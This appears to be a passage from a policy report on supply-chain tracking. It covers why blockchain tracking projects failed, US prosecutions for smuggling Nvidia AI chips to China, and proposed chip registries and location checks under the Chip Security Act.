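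In 2018 a Chinese official gave the same 8% for more than 80,000 projects and put their average life at 1.22 years, according to China Money Network's *Chinese Official Says Blockchain Projects Globally Had Average Life Span* (2018). The official was probably repeating Deloitte's figure. Constellation Research's *Less Than 20% of Blockchain Pilots Progress to Production* opens by claiming that 80% to 90% of company projects never get past a trial, but cites no source. Gould (2025), in a University of Surrey press release titled *Blockchain startups are failing*, gives "up to 90%" for start-ups, but the study it describes is about how founders lead their companies. None of these figures can serve as a failure rate for supply-chain tracking, and nobody seems to have published a sound one for the years since 2020.

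### Did false data close them?

None of the closing statements mentions false data. Maersk blamed a lack of industry collaboration and told the news site ShippingWatch of an "unwillingness among central players to share the necessary data" (Wright, 2022, *Maersk, IBM abandon blockchain platform*). The banks' networks cited slow growth and a lack of funding. Everledger's founder blamed an investor, and IBM gave no reason for withdrawing the suite that carried Food Trust.

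These statements are weak evidence by themselves, because a company that is closing has little reason to admit that its records were unreliable. Its rivals and critics are freer to say so. In GTR's *TradeLens failure ‘the most exciting time’ for GSBN, says CEO*, Bertrand Chen, who runs the competing shipping network GSBN, blamed TradeLens's pursuit of profit and the number of companies it needed data from. HFS Research's *Blockchain won’t die with TradeLens; write it off at your peril* blames paper documents and distrust of Maersk. Neither source mentions shippers lying about their cargo.

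Comparing the industries suggests that false data was not the main reason projects closed. Of the five industries, the Central African minerals trade has the best-documented false entries, yet ITSCI is still operating. The three trade-finance networks were less exposed to false entries, and all of them closed.

### The argument from cheaper databases

The data-entry problem may still have hurt these projects indirectly, by leaving them with less to sell. A ledger can't show that goods match their record, so buyers who want that assurance still have to pay for inspections, scans or certificates. The ledger itself offers them a way to share data, but an ordinary database run by one organisation can do that too, usually for less money. On this argument, customers had no good reason to pay extra for a shared ledger, and the companies selling one ran out of money.

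Tracr is consistent with this, even though it offers evidence about the diamond as well as shared data. That evidence comes from De Beers's scanners and GIA's laboratory, and the scans would be just as useful in a database that GIA ran by itself. Tracr's growth shows that a company can build a service around a ledger by adding good measurements, but not that the ledger is needed.

GSBN is a harder case for the argument because it mostly sells data sharing and has still lasted. BIMCO, an international association of shipowners, announced in September that it was joining GSBN's board (BIMCO, 2026). Ledger Insights reported that GSBN's network supported 120,000 electronic bills of lading in 2023, and India Seatrade News reported a total of over 550,000 by the middle of 2025. That total is still only about 1.2% of the bills that carriers issue in a single year.

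GSBN's service and funding help explain its survival. To transfer a bill of lading, it has to establish who holds the bill, not what is in the container, so the data-entry problem harms its service less. Its funding also differs from TradeLens's. Ledger Insights' *Shipping blockchain network GSBN adds Portbase, ICTSI and Westport as members* lists carriers and port operators among the founding investors, and these companies use the network themselves. Chen told GTR that nobody invests in GSBN "to make the big bucks", and that it would be workable if it could pay for its servers and a very small staff.

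GSBN and TradeLens both used Hyperledger Fabric, so the cost of that software can't fully explain why only TradeLens closed. Chen's explanation deserves some caution because it favors GSBN's own model, but GSBN's lower costs and more patient owners are real differences.

The claim that a database would be cheaper has better support. MonetaGo helps banks detect companies that borrow from several of them against the same invoice. It built a blockchain system for this in India but rejected the technology for its global service because it would have slowed transactions and raised costs, Wass reports. Komgo, a platform for commodity trade finance, dropped its blockchain-based letter of credit for similar reasons. It was the only one of the four main trade-finance networks still operating when Contour closed. Komgo's technology chief told Wass that many of its customers' problems "don't require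 a complicated and expensive technical architecture". Competing banks use MonetaGo, so rivals will sometimes accept a central service if it protects their data.

But cheaper technology would not necessarily have saved the networks that closed. In 2020, we.trade lost €8 million on revenue of €4 million, which implies costs of about €12 million. A free database would have closed the gap only if the ledger accounted for two-thirds of those costs, which seems unlikely for a young company with staff to pay. At 60 or 70 transactions a month, Contour would have struggled with any software. The argument explains well why a blockchain gave these companies no lasting advantage, but not why they attracted so few customers.

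### Who does the work and who gains

A tracking system can be worthwhile for an industry as a whole but cost most of its companies more than they gain from it. In an invented example, a retailer has 40 lettuce suppliers. Faster tracing saves the retailer an average of $1.5 million a year, because in an outbreak it can remove one supplier's bags instead of emptying every shelf. Each supplier spends $20,000 a year on labels, scanners and staff time but gains an average of only $5,000, from the chance that a quick trace will rule out its crop as the source.

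| Illustration | Yearly gain | Yearly cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $1,500,000 | $100,000 | +$1,400,000 |
| Each supplier | $5,000 | $20,000 | −$15,000 |
| All 40 suppliers | $200,000 | $800,000 | −$600,000 |
| Everyone together | $1,700,000 | $900,000 | +$800,000 |

No supplier would join by choice, even though the group would be $800,000 better off. The retailer could pay each supplier $15,000 to cover its loss and still gain $800,000. A retailer with enough buying power can instead order its suppliers to join and keep the whole $1.4 million.

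Walmart ordered its suppliers to use a blockchain tracking system. Its letter promised that the system would be low-cost and create value for the whole supply chain, but ProFood World recalled an earlier "debacle", when Walmart had pushed suppliers to adopt radio tags. Maersk could not order its rivals to join its system, and De Beers doesn't need to order anyone because it registers its own stones.

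Poor incentives can also make the data worse. A supplier who loses money on the system has a reason to put as little work into it as possible, for example by recording a whole day's harvest under one lot code instead of ten. Every entry would be true, but a recall might cover ten times as much lettuce. Caldarelli similarly argues that a company is unlikely to upload information about a product's origin that would damage its image. People who gain from accurate records will take more trouble over them, so the commercial problem and the data-entry problem are partly connected.

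Contour offers some evidence that people will enter data willingly when they benefit from it. Wegner told GTR that customers were happy to type in the details of a letter of credit because they could draft it together with the seller and the bank instead of sending documents back and forth. But this was true only of companies that tried Contour. DigFin reports that most corporations thought it made life easier for banks, and that some large finance departments still liked sending faxes.

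Some companies may not know whether they would gain from a shared ledger. *A Framework for the Profitable Integration of Distributed Ledger Technologies* (Gürpinar, Henke and Düdder, 2025) reports that firms have difficulty working out how one affects their profits. A small farm has good reason to wait if it is asked to pay now for a benefit that even a multinational has trouble estimating.

### The case for shared ledgers

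Defenders can point to benefits that don't depend on catching liars, most obviously faster recalls. In Walmart's announcement of the leafy-greens order, Robert Tauxe of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that better tracing would help find the source of an outbreak, coordinate recalls and learn where past problems began. Most contaminated food reaches shops by accident, so honest records are useful even if a determined cheat could enter false ones. As with Walmart's mango trace, though, the ledger deserves credit only where companies would refuse to put the same records in a central database.

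A shared ledger also gives rival companies one agreed version of events. When a sender and a receiver count a delivery differently, the ledger can't show which count is right, but both companies will see the disagreement that day and can recount while the goods are still in the warehouse. Companies with separate databases might not notice until someone disputes an invoice months later. Constellation Research argues that the most sensible uses of the technology involve several independent parties who need to agree, in real time, on the contents of a shared record.

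The third benefit is evidence for later disputes. Chen told GTR that the technical side of moving bills of lading between platforms is nearly solved, and that the real difficulty is deciding who is liable if something goes wrong. A project summary, *Global Shipping Business Network (GSBN)*, lists a permanent record of each step as one way to address this. Two companies that keep copies of each other's signed messages have much of the same protection. The ledger also provides an agreed order of events, which matters when a third company claims to have received the bill first.

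### When several record-keepers need one

Suppose a trader signs an electronic bill of lading over to a bank in Singapore at 10:00 and signs the same bill over to a bank in Hamburg a minute later. Each bank may be about to lend against the same cargo. They need to agree which transfer came first before either of them pays, because both signatures are genuine and checking signatures won't protect the banks.

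If both banks trust the same registrar, the registrar can keep the list in an ordinary database and reject the second transfer. A shared ledger becomes useful when every possible registrar has a stake in the result. If the only candidates are the two banks and the carrier, for example, each might favour itself in a dispute. They can run the ledger together and require most of them to accept each entry, so that no single party can quietly change the order of entries.

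A cheaper option between these two is for a central operator to keep an ordinary database and send every member a chained hash of its records each evening. Members can then detect tampering, as long as they compare their hashes with one another. Otherwise, the operator could show different members different versions of the records. The operator could still refuse to record an entry or shut the service down.

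A full shared ledger is worth its extra cost only when several parties need to write to the same record, one party's entry could harm another, and there is no operator they all trust to accept entries fairly and put them in order. The parties must also run their own copies rather than leave that to one company. Businesses can often find an acceptable operator, such as a regulator, a standards body or a non-profit they own together, but rival governments may not.

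Walmart's lettuce growers each mostly recorded their own crop, and Walmart had enough power to choose the operator itself. The same may have been true of many other projects. In 2019, researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School found that 77% of live business blockchain networks had little in common with systems in which several parties must agree on the record. Ledger Insights reported that a single company had founded 71% of the 67 networks the researchers observed, while groups of companies had founded 22%.

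## AI chips: false records behind diverted shipments

Companies need a US licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China or Hong Kong. Smugglers have sent them without one, and in the cases US prosecutors have described, the paperwork usually named a permitted buyer or country. Most of these cases involve Nvidia, the US company whose processors (GPUs) train and run many of the leading AI models.

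The US government restricts the chips because they have military as well as commercial uses. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chair, Tim Scott, names three ways around the rules: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access, in which a Chinese developer uses chips in a place like Malaysia over the internet. Better records of where chips are could help with the first two but would do little about remote access, because the chips stay where their owner declared them to be.

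### The records that exist now

Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which build them into servers, often eight to a server. A server may then pass through a reseller and warehouses in several countries before anyone switches it on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, can draw on five main kinds of record.

| Record | Who makes it | What it establishes |
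|---|---|---|
| Export licence | BIS, when an exporter applies | What the government approved, not where the goods went |
| End-user statement | The buyer | Who will use the chips, on the buyer's word |
| Sales invoice | The seller | Whom the seller billed, and for what |
| Serial number | The manufacturer | Which unit this is, if the sticker is still on the right one |
| On-site check | BIS officers | What was at the address that day |

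Many shipments legally had no licence. In a Los Angeles case, prosecutors said exports to Malaysia and Singapore did not require one when the goods left the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. A smuggler who wrote "Malaysia" on the form therefore avoided both the government's review and its ban. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department said advanced chips would need a licence for export to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

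On-site checks take longer to arrange than invoice checks. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police in June 2025 and interviewed the chief executive. The case has since become a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

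### Dummy servers in a warehouse

The largest prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the allegations.

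A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro received false documents indicating that the company would use the servers itself. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth was shipped there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, though they don't allege that the full $2.5 billion worth went to China.

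Super Micro's compliance team came to check the servers in August 2025. The real ones were already gone, so the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes.

Some of the replicas were used again when the Commerce Department planned its own inspection. The day before the planned visit, Sun and another broker loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

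The Department of Justice's announcement does not explain what first made investigators suspicious. The video is strong evidence of the relabelling, but it was recorded late in the scheme, long after the shipments of spring 2025.

A court filing showed on 9 October 2026 that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that one of the four was conspiracy to obstruct justice. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to November and the sentencing to September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, told Fox News that it had put the two employees on leave and dropped the contractor.

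### Nvidia chips under another name

In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who was receiving them. More than $50 million came by wire transfer from China.

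The same investigation led to charges against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the US arm of a Chinese IT firm. Prosecutors allege that straw buyers obtained Nvidia chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. At several US warehouses, Gong's workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The export papers listed the chips as generic computer parts.

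Federal agents detained some of the goods, and Yuan allegedly helped work out a story to get them back. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash over the whole operation. When the Department of Justice announced the case in December 2025, Hsu was due to be sentenced in February 2026, and Gong and Yuan were in custody awaiting further proceedings.

### Servers for Malaysia and Singapore

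The FBI's case against Greg Lui, owner of the Californian computer dealer EarthMade, became public when he was arrested on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) alleges that Lui used false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries.

*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes the indictment, which alleges that in 2023 and 2024 EarthMade bought restricted servers, named acceptable users and destinations on the documents, and sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Between January and October 2024 it received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. Lui faces three charges, including conspiracy to launder money, and none of the allegations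 has been proved in court.

The $176 million is suspicious because shipping companies don't usually buy AI servers. Anyone who compared the stated users with the bank transfers would have had a reason to ask questions. In Hsu's case too, the money came from China while the paperwork listed somewhere else.

A seller can also become suspicious before anything ships. According to The Daily Signal, a criminal complaint against three people named Zheng, Kelly and English describes an attempt to order 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed an export licence for China. The purchases seem to have fallen through by February 2024, and according to the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro alerted the authorities.

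### Would a shared ledger have helped?

Sorted by type, the falsehoods look like this:

| Case | False entry | Substitution | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | The buyer as final user | Replicas carrying real serial-number stickers | The onward shipment to China |
| Hsu | The goods and their recipients | None alleged | The true destination |
| Gong and Yuan | The customers, the brand and the type of goods | None, since the goods stayed and the label changed | The chips' true identity on export |
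| Lui | The users and destinations | None alleged | The onward shipment to China |

Every case includes a false entry, which a tamper-evident ledger would have preserved. The Super Micro scheme would have been especially hard to catch by comparing entries, because prosecutors say there were conspirators at both the seller and the buyer. If both had signed records naming the Southeast Asian company as the final user, the records would have matched.

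None of the cases clearly involves duplication, although the stickers come close. A server in China may still report its original number electronically while a replica in a warehouse has the same number on a sticker. A ledger could flag the conflict only if someone in China entered the number, and a customer who knowingly bought smuggled servers has no reason to. That customer also received what it paid for, so it has no reason to complain, unlike the HIV patients whose complaints about receiving the wrong pills exposed the forged histories.

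Omissions are hard to detect for a similar reason. If the ledger had tracked each of Gong's chips from Nvidia to a straw buyer in the United States, the records would have ended with that buyer. They would also end with the buyer if an honest company had installed the chip and planned to use it for five years.

A ledger might still have shortened some investigations. If BIS could have seen every sale as it happened, it would not have had to ask Nvidia for its Megaspeed records a year or so after becoming suspicious. It might also have noticed one little-known company buying billions of dollars' worth of servers. As with Walmart's mangoes, though, an ordinary database that sellers had to update would provide the same benefits.

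A permanent record of signed false statements would matter less for chips than for coffee or medicine. Prosecutors already had plenty of evidence, including encrypted messages, bank transfers and the video of the hair dryer, but they had trouble finding out about the diversions in time.

### What an inspector could have done

A better inspection would probably have exposed the replicas, since they didn't work. Suppose a warehouse contains 2,000 boxed servers and 100 of them are dummies. An inspector who compares every sticker with the invoice will find nothing wrong, but opening and testing 45 servers chosen at random gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy (1 − 0.95^45). If nearly all the servers are dummies, as prosecutors allege here, testing one or two is enough.

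The inspector has to choose which servers to test. If the buyer chooses, it can keep a few real ones to show the inspector.

Electricity demand offers another way to check whether a buyer is the final user. In Lui's case, one order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 servers. An eight-chip server can draw around 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take close to 90 megawatts, before cooling. A final user would have a very large data centre, or at least a contract to use one. Billions of dollars' worth of fast-ageing servers boxed up in a rented warehouse should have prompted questions, even if every box had been full.

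This is easy to see afterwards, and the price is only a guide, since newer servers cost more. The company could also have claimed that its data centre was late, but an inspector can check that by visiting the site, which isn't possible with a signed statement about the final user. *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, argues in its title that companies can't be left to police themselves. But the government's own inspectors faced the same dummies, so changing who inspects is not enough if they still look only at stickers.

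### How many chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their activity, so analysts have to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

The later court cases allow a rough check. Lui's order works out to about $35,000 a chip if each server held eight chips. Dividing the values prosecutors allege by that price gives the following chip counts.

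| Case | Value alleged | Implied number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, spring 2025 only | At least $510 million | 14,500 |
| Lui, 2023–2024 | More than $300 million | 8,500 |
| Hsu, October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | 4,500 |
| Total | At least $970 million | 27,500 |

If all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro purchases went to China, the total would rise to about 84,000. The 750 servers in the Thai case averaged about $227,000 each. Using that price would raise the 27,500 figure to around 34,000, while the prices of the more expensive 2025 models would lower it.

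These figures suggest that the bottom of the think tank's range is too low. The $176 million EarthMade received from the Malaysian shippers over ten months of 2024 would buy about 5,000 chips if it all went on restricted servers. That is about half of the think tank's low estimate for the year, and one Californian dealer is unlikely to have handled half of all the smuggling.

The court cases provide much less evidence for the top of the range. Prosecutors can count only what they have found, and the table leaves out cases elsewhere, such as one in Taiwan, where prosecutors charged nine people in August over 130 servers with newer Nvidia chips. They say 74 of those servers entered China, EconoTimes reports. The Department of Justice says its six investigations since the start of the current Trump administration, with 17 defendants, involve "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. At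 Lui's price, each extra billion dollars would add about 28,000 chips. A true total of well over 100,000 across several years is plausible, but the court cases can't establish it.

### Huang's testimony and Nvidia's defence

Nvidia long maintained that smugglers were not getting its most advanced chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abandoned that claim in the first week of December 2026, when Congress questioned him about Megaspeed and his relationship with one of its former executives.

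On 1 December Huang opened a closed interview in the House with a prepared statement, quoted in Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. He said that Nvidia had complied with all export laws and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, after 11 hours Huang had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up there.

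Huang repeated the admission in public two days later. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, and that he called the supply chain "very complicated". Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) notes that he still maintained Nvidia had obeyed the export rules.

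The two positions are compatible. Huang, quoted in Xiong (2026), *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy*, claims that Nvidia did not sell restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them. A company can meet that standard and still supply smugglers whose paperwork is good enough. It also earns revenue from each sale, so it has little reason to look harder. One senator asked whether Nvidia's ignorance was wilful blindness or incompetence.

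Huang's account of Megaspeed gives the critics some support. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he learned of the government's investigation in 2024, and that Nvidia later found out Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. That reluctance is a stronger warning sign than most of what appears on an invoice.

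Nvidia's senior executives don't seem to have paid much attention to its records either. According to the House committee's Republican majority, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it stopped the sales. *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) quotes Meeks as saying that Huang named Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, as the person in charge of export compliance, and that Teter said it wasn't really him. These are lawmakers' summaries of closed interviews, so Nvidia might describe the exchanges differently.

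Some evidence also favours Nvidia. Nvidia helped expose the Thai orders, and it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 although, by its account, the government had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent Nvidia a formal letter requiring a licence for those sales. Commerce officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so they may have had better grounds for suspicion than Nvidia.

Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on export controls. Huang told the senators that the company can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. He also said it has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, so Nvidia evidently thinks it can learn more about where its chips are than the sales records show.

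## Chip registries, location checks and records of computing use

A chip registry would be an official list of advanced AI chips, with the owner and location of each. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in or near the place its owner declares. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department use both.

The bill is close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and related chip bills for the first time on 3 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval leaders needed to attach the bills to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Leaders had not released the final text by 4 December.

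### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill has become less strict about the verification method since Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip the bill covered. A July 2025 draft also accepted on-site audits and company certifications. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

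In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a fuller text for the defence act. It covers chips and computers for AI data centres that companies export or later transfer abroad. Within a year, the department would have to require a way to check whether each product had gone to a forbidden destination. It could accept any of these:

- regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's site
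- regular statements from a US-based company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The second option suits large American cloud companies. They would have to certify that they keep continuous, secure control of their chips, including during repair and disposal.

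The June text also says the department "may" keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end-user of each. The department could require anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips to supply this information. The record would in effect be a chip registry, and reported transfers would keep it up to date. But the text sets no deadline for reporting a sale, and the department could decide not to keep the record.

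Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with verifying a treaty later. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, also objects to the deadlines. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so the requirement might not come until four years after the bill becomes law.

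A smaller change between March and June may matter more. The March version that Rehman quotes required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. Under the June text, the rule "may" include that duty but does not have to. Without it, a company could notice that 500 chips had stopped responding and not report it.

The bill also doesn't apply to chips while they are in the United States. Because its legal duty begins at export, it depends on exporters disclosing that they are exporting chips, which the smugglers in the Texas case allegedly concealed. Nvidia could close much of this gap by supplying the same checking software with every chip it sells worldwide.

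### Binding a chip to its record

Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Faisal, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". An ordinary tag could be moved to another item, like the serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case, but a secret key inside the chip is much harder to move. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers, which they can use to authenticate themselves.

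In outline, a check using such a key works like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a private key in the chip and records the matching public key with the serial number.
2. An inspector later sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the recorded public key.

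The random number stops a cheat from reusing an old answer. A dummy server would fail at the third step, even if its sticker looked genuine. The inspector can also run the test from another continent, whereas a diamond has to be examined in person.

Some engineers have proposed combining this kind of physical binding with a blockchain. In *Enabling IC Traceability via Blockchain Pegged to Embedded PUF* (2019), Islam and Kundu proposed a system to keep counterfeit chips out of the supply chain. It uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. The output serves as a kind of fingerprint that links each chip to a blockchain record of who has owned it.

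A buyer could use such a record to reject a counterfeit chip, or one sold by someone other than its recorded owner. This is close to the MediLedger design for medicines, with a better link between the record and the object. It would be less useful against smuggling, because a customer who knowingly buys a smuggled chip doesn't care who the recorded owner is. The fingerprint would work just as well with an ordinary database.

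The private key inside a chip can also be extracted, and a cheap computer in Malaysia can then sign for a chip that is now in Shenzhen. Each chip has its own key, so a thief who had to take chips apart would have to repeat the work for each one. But a flaw in the firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, could expose many keys at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably not secure enough, and that governments might need new chips for some of these checks.

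### How a timed reply limits distance

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes trusted "landmark" servers in known places that send a challenge to a chip and time its answer. A signed answer shows which chip replied, and the timing limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most about 150*t* kilometres from the server.

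If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must have come from within 1,500 km, the farthest a signal could travel each way at the speed of light in a vacuum. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit for a signal sent entirely by fibre is about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer because a cheat might send part of the signal by radio. Both figures treat the whole 10 milliseconds as travel time. If signing takes at least 2 milliseconds, at most 8 are left for travel, and the limits fall to 1,200 km and 800 km.

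A dishonest owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer. Suppose the owner puts an ordinary computer in Malaysia, near a landmark server in Singapore, and has it forward each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so the signed answer would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, or at least 17 even at the speed of light, and would miss a 10-millisecond limit.

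The result depends heavily on where the server is. A circle with a 1,500 km radius around Singapore does not reach mainland China, but one around Bangkok does, because China's Yunnan province begins roughly 800 km to the north. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests combining distances from several servers and adding other methods for data centres near a restricted country's border.

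Adding servers improves accuracy only up to a point, because internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal takes a third of a millisecond to travel that distance by fibre and back, so this accuracy would require a nearby server and very small delays. Even then, the check couldn't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, though identifying the right country is often enough for export controls.

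A good reply to a location check doesn't show who owns the chip, who is renting it or what it is computing, so it can't detect remote access. It also doesn't show where the chip will be later.

A chip that stops replying is harder to interpret than one that replies late. A buyer in China can disconnect a smuggled chip from the internet, so the system will probably never show it in Shenzhen, only that it has stopped replying. If a data centre has 10,000 chips, 200 of them are normally off for repairs or upgrades, and 50 more disappear, the operator sees 250 silent chips and can't immediately tell which ones were stolen. The Chip Security Act allows "reasonable time" to repair a checking mechanism before anyone has to report a failure. This is fair to honest operators, but it also gives smugglers more time before anyone has to report a silent chip.

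Location checks are therefore useful mainly for ruling out the chips that respond, so that officials can ask the registered owner to produce the rest. This helps only if the registry names a real owner whom officials can reach and penalise.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of this job. Wccftech described an early, optional version that indicated which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud companies outside the United States to use the software, called Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer firms that rent out AI chips over the internet. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and would let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites to check on chips it had shipped.

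A small program on each server sends data about the chips to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's technical description, each chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device. Another Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but not where the chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays to determine location.

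The signed check, the strongest part of the system, works only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation but can't verify it this way. The H100 and H200 chips in the Texas case were Hoppers, so the signed check would not have covered them.

The initial 100,000 chips are also fewer than the 140,000 that the Center for a New American Security gave as its middle estimate for smuggling to China in 2024 alone. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, what happens to companies that refuse, or whether BIS will see the data outside audits.

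Some customers have a good reason to co-operate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at the computer company International Computer Concepts, says that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helps the company win approval for sales in Malaysia, "we're going to do it". TradeLens never had such a strong incentive to offer. ITSCI does, and some exporters cheat to get its tags. A smuggler would likewise agree to install Fleet Intelligence, then switch it off after delivery.

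Nvidia would also be checking on its own customers. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by running its own landmark servers and receiving the signed replies directly.

### The objections

Chipmakers' first objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

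Fleet Intelligence now makes it hard to argue that location checks are generally infeasible, but it doesn't show whether they can withstand a determined smuggler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates timed location checks as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries might make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

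The security objection is stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would create new weaknesses in American chips and the systems that depend on them. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" them.

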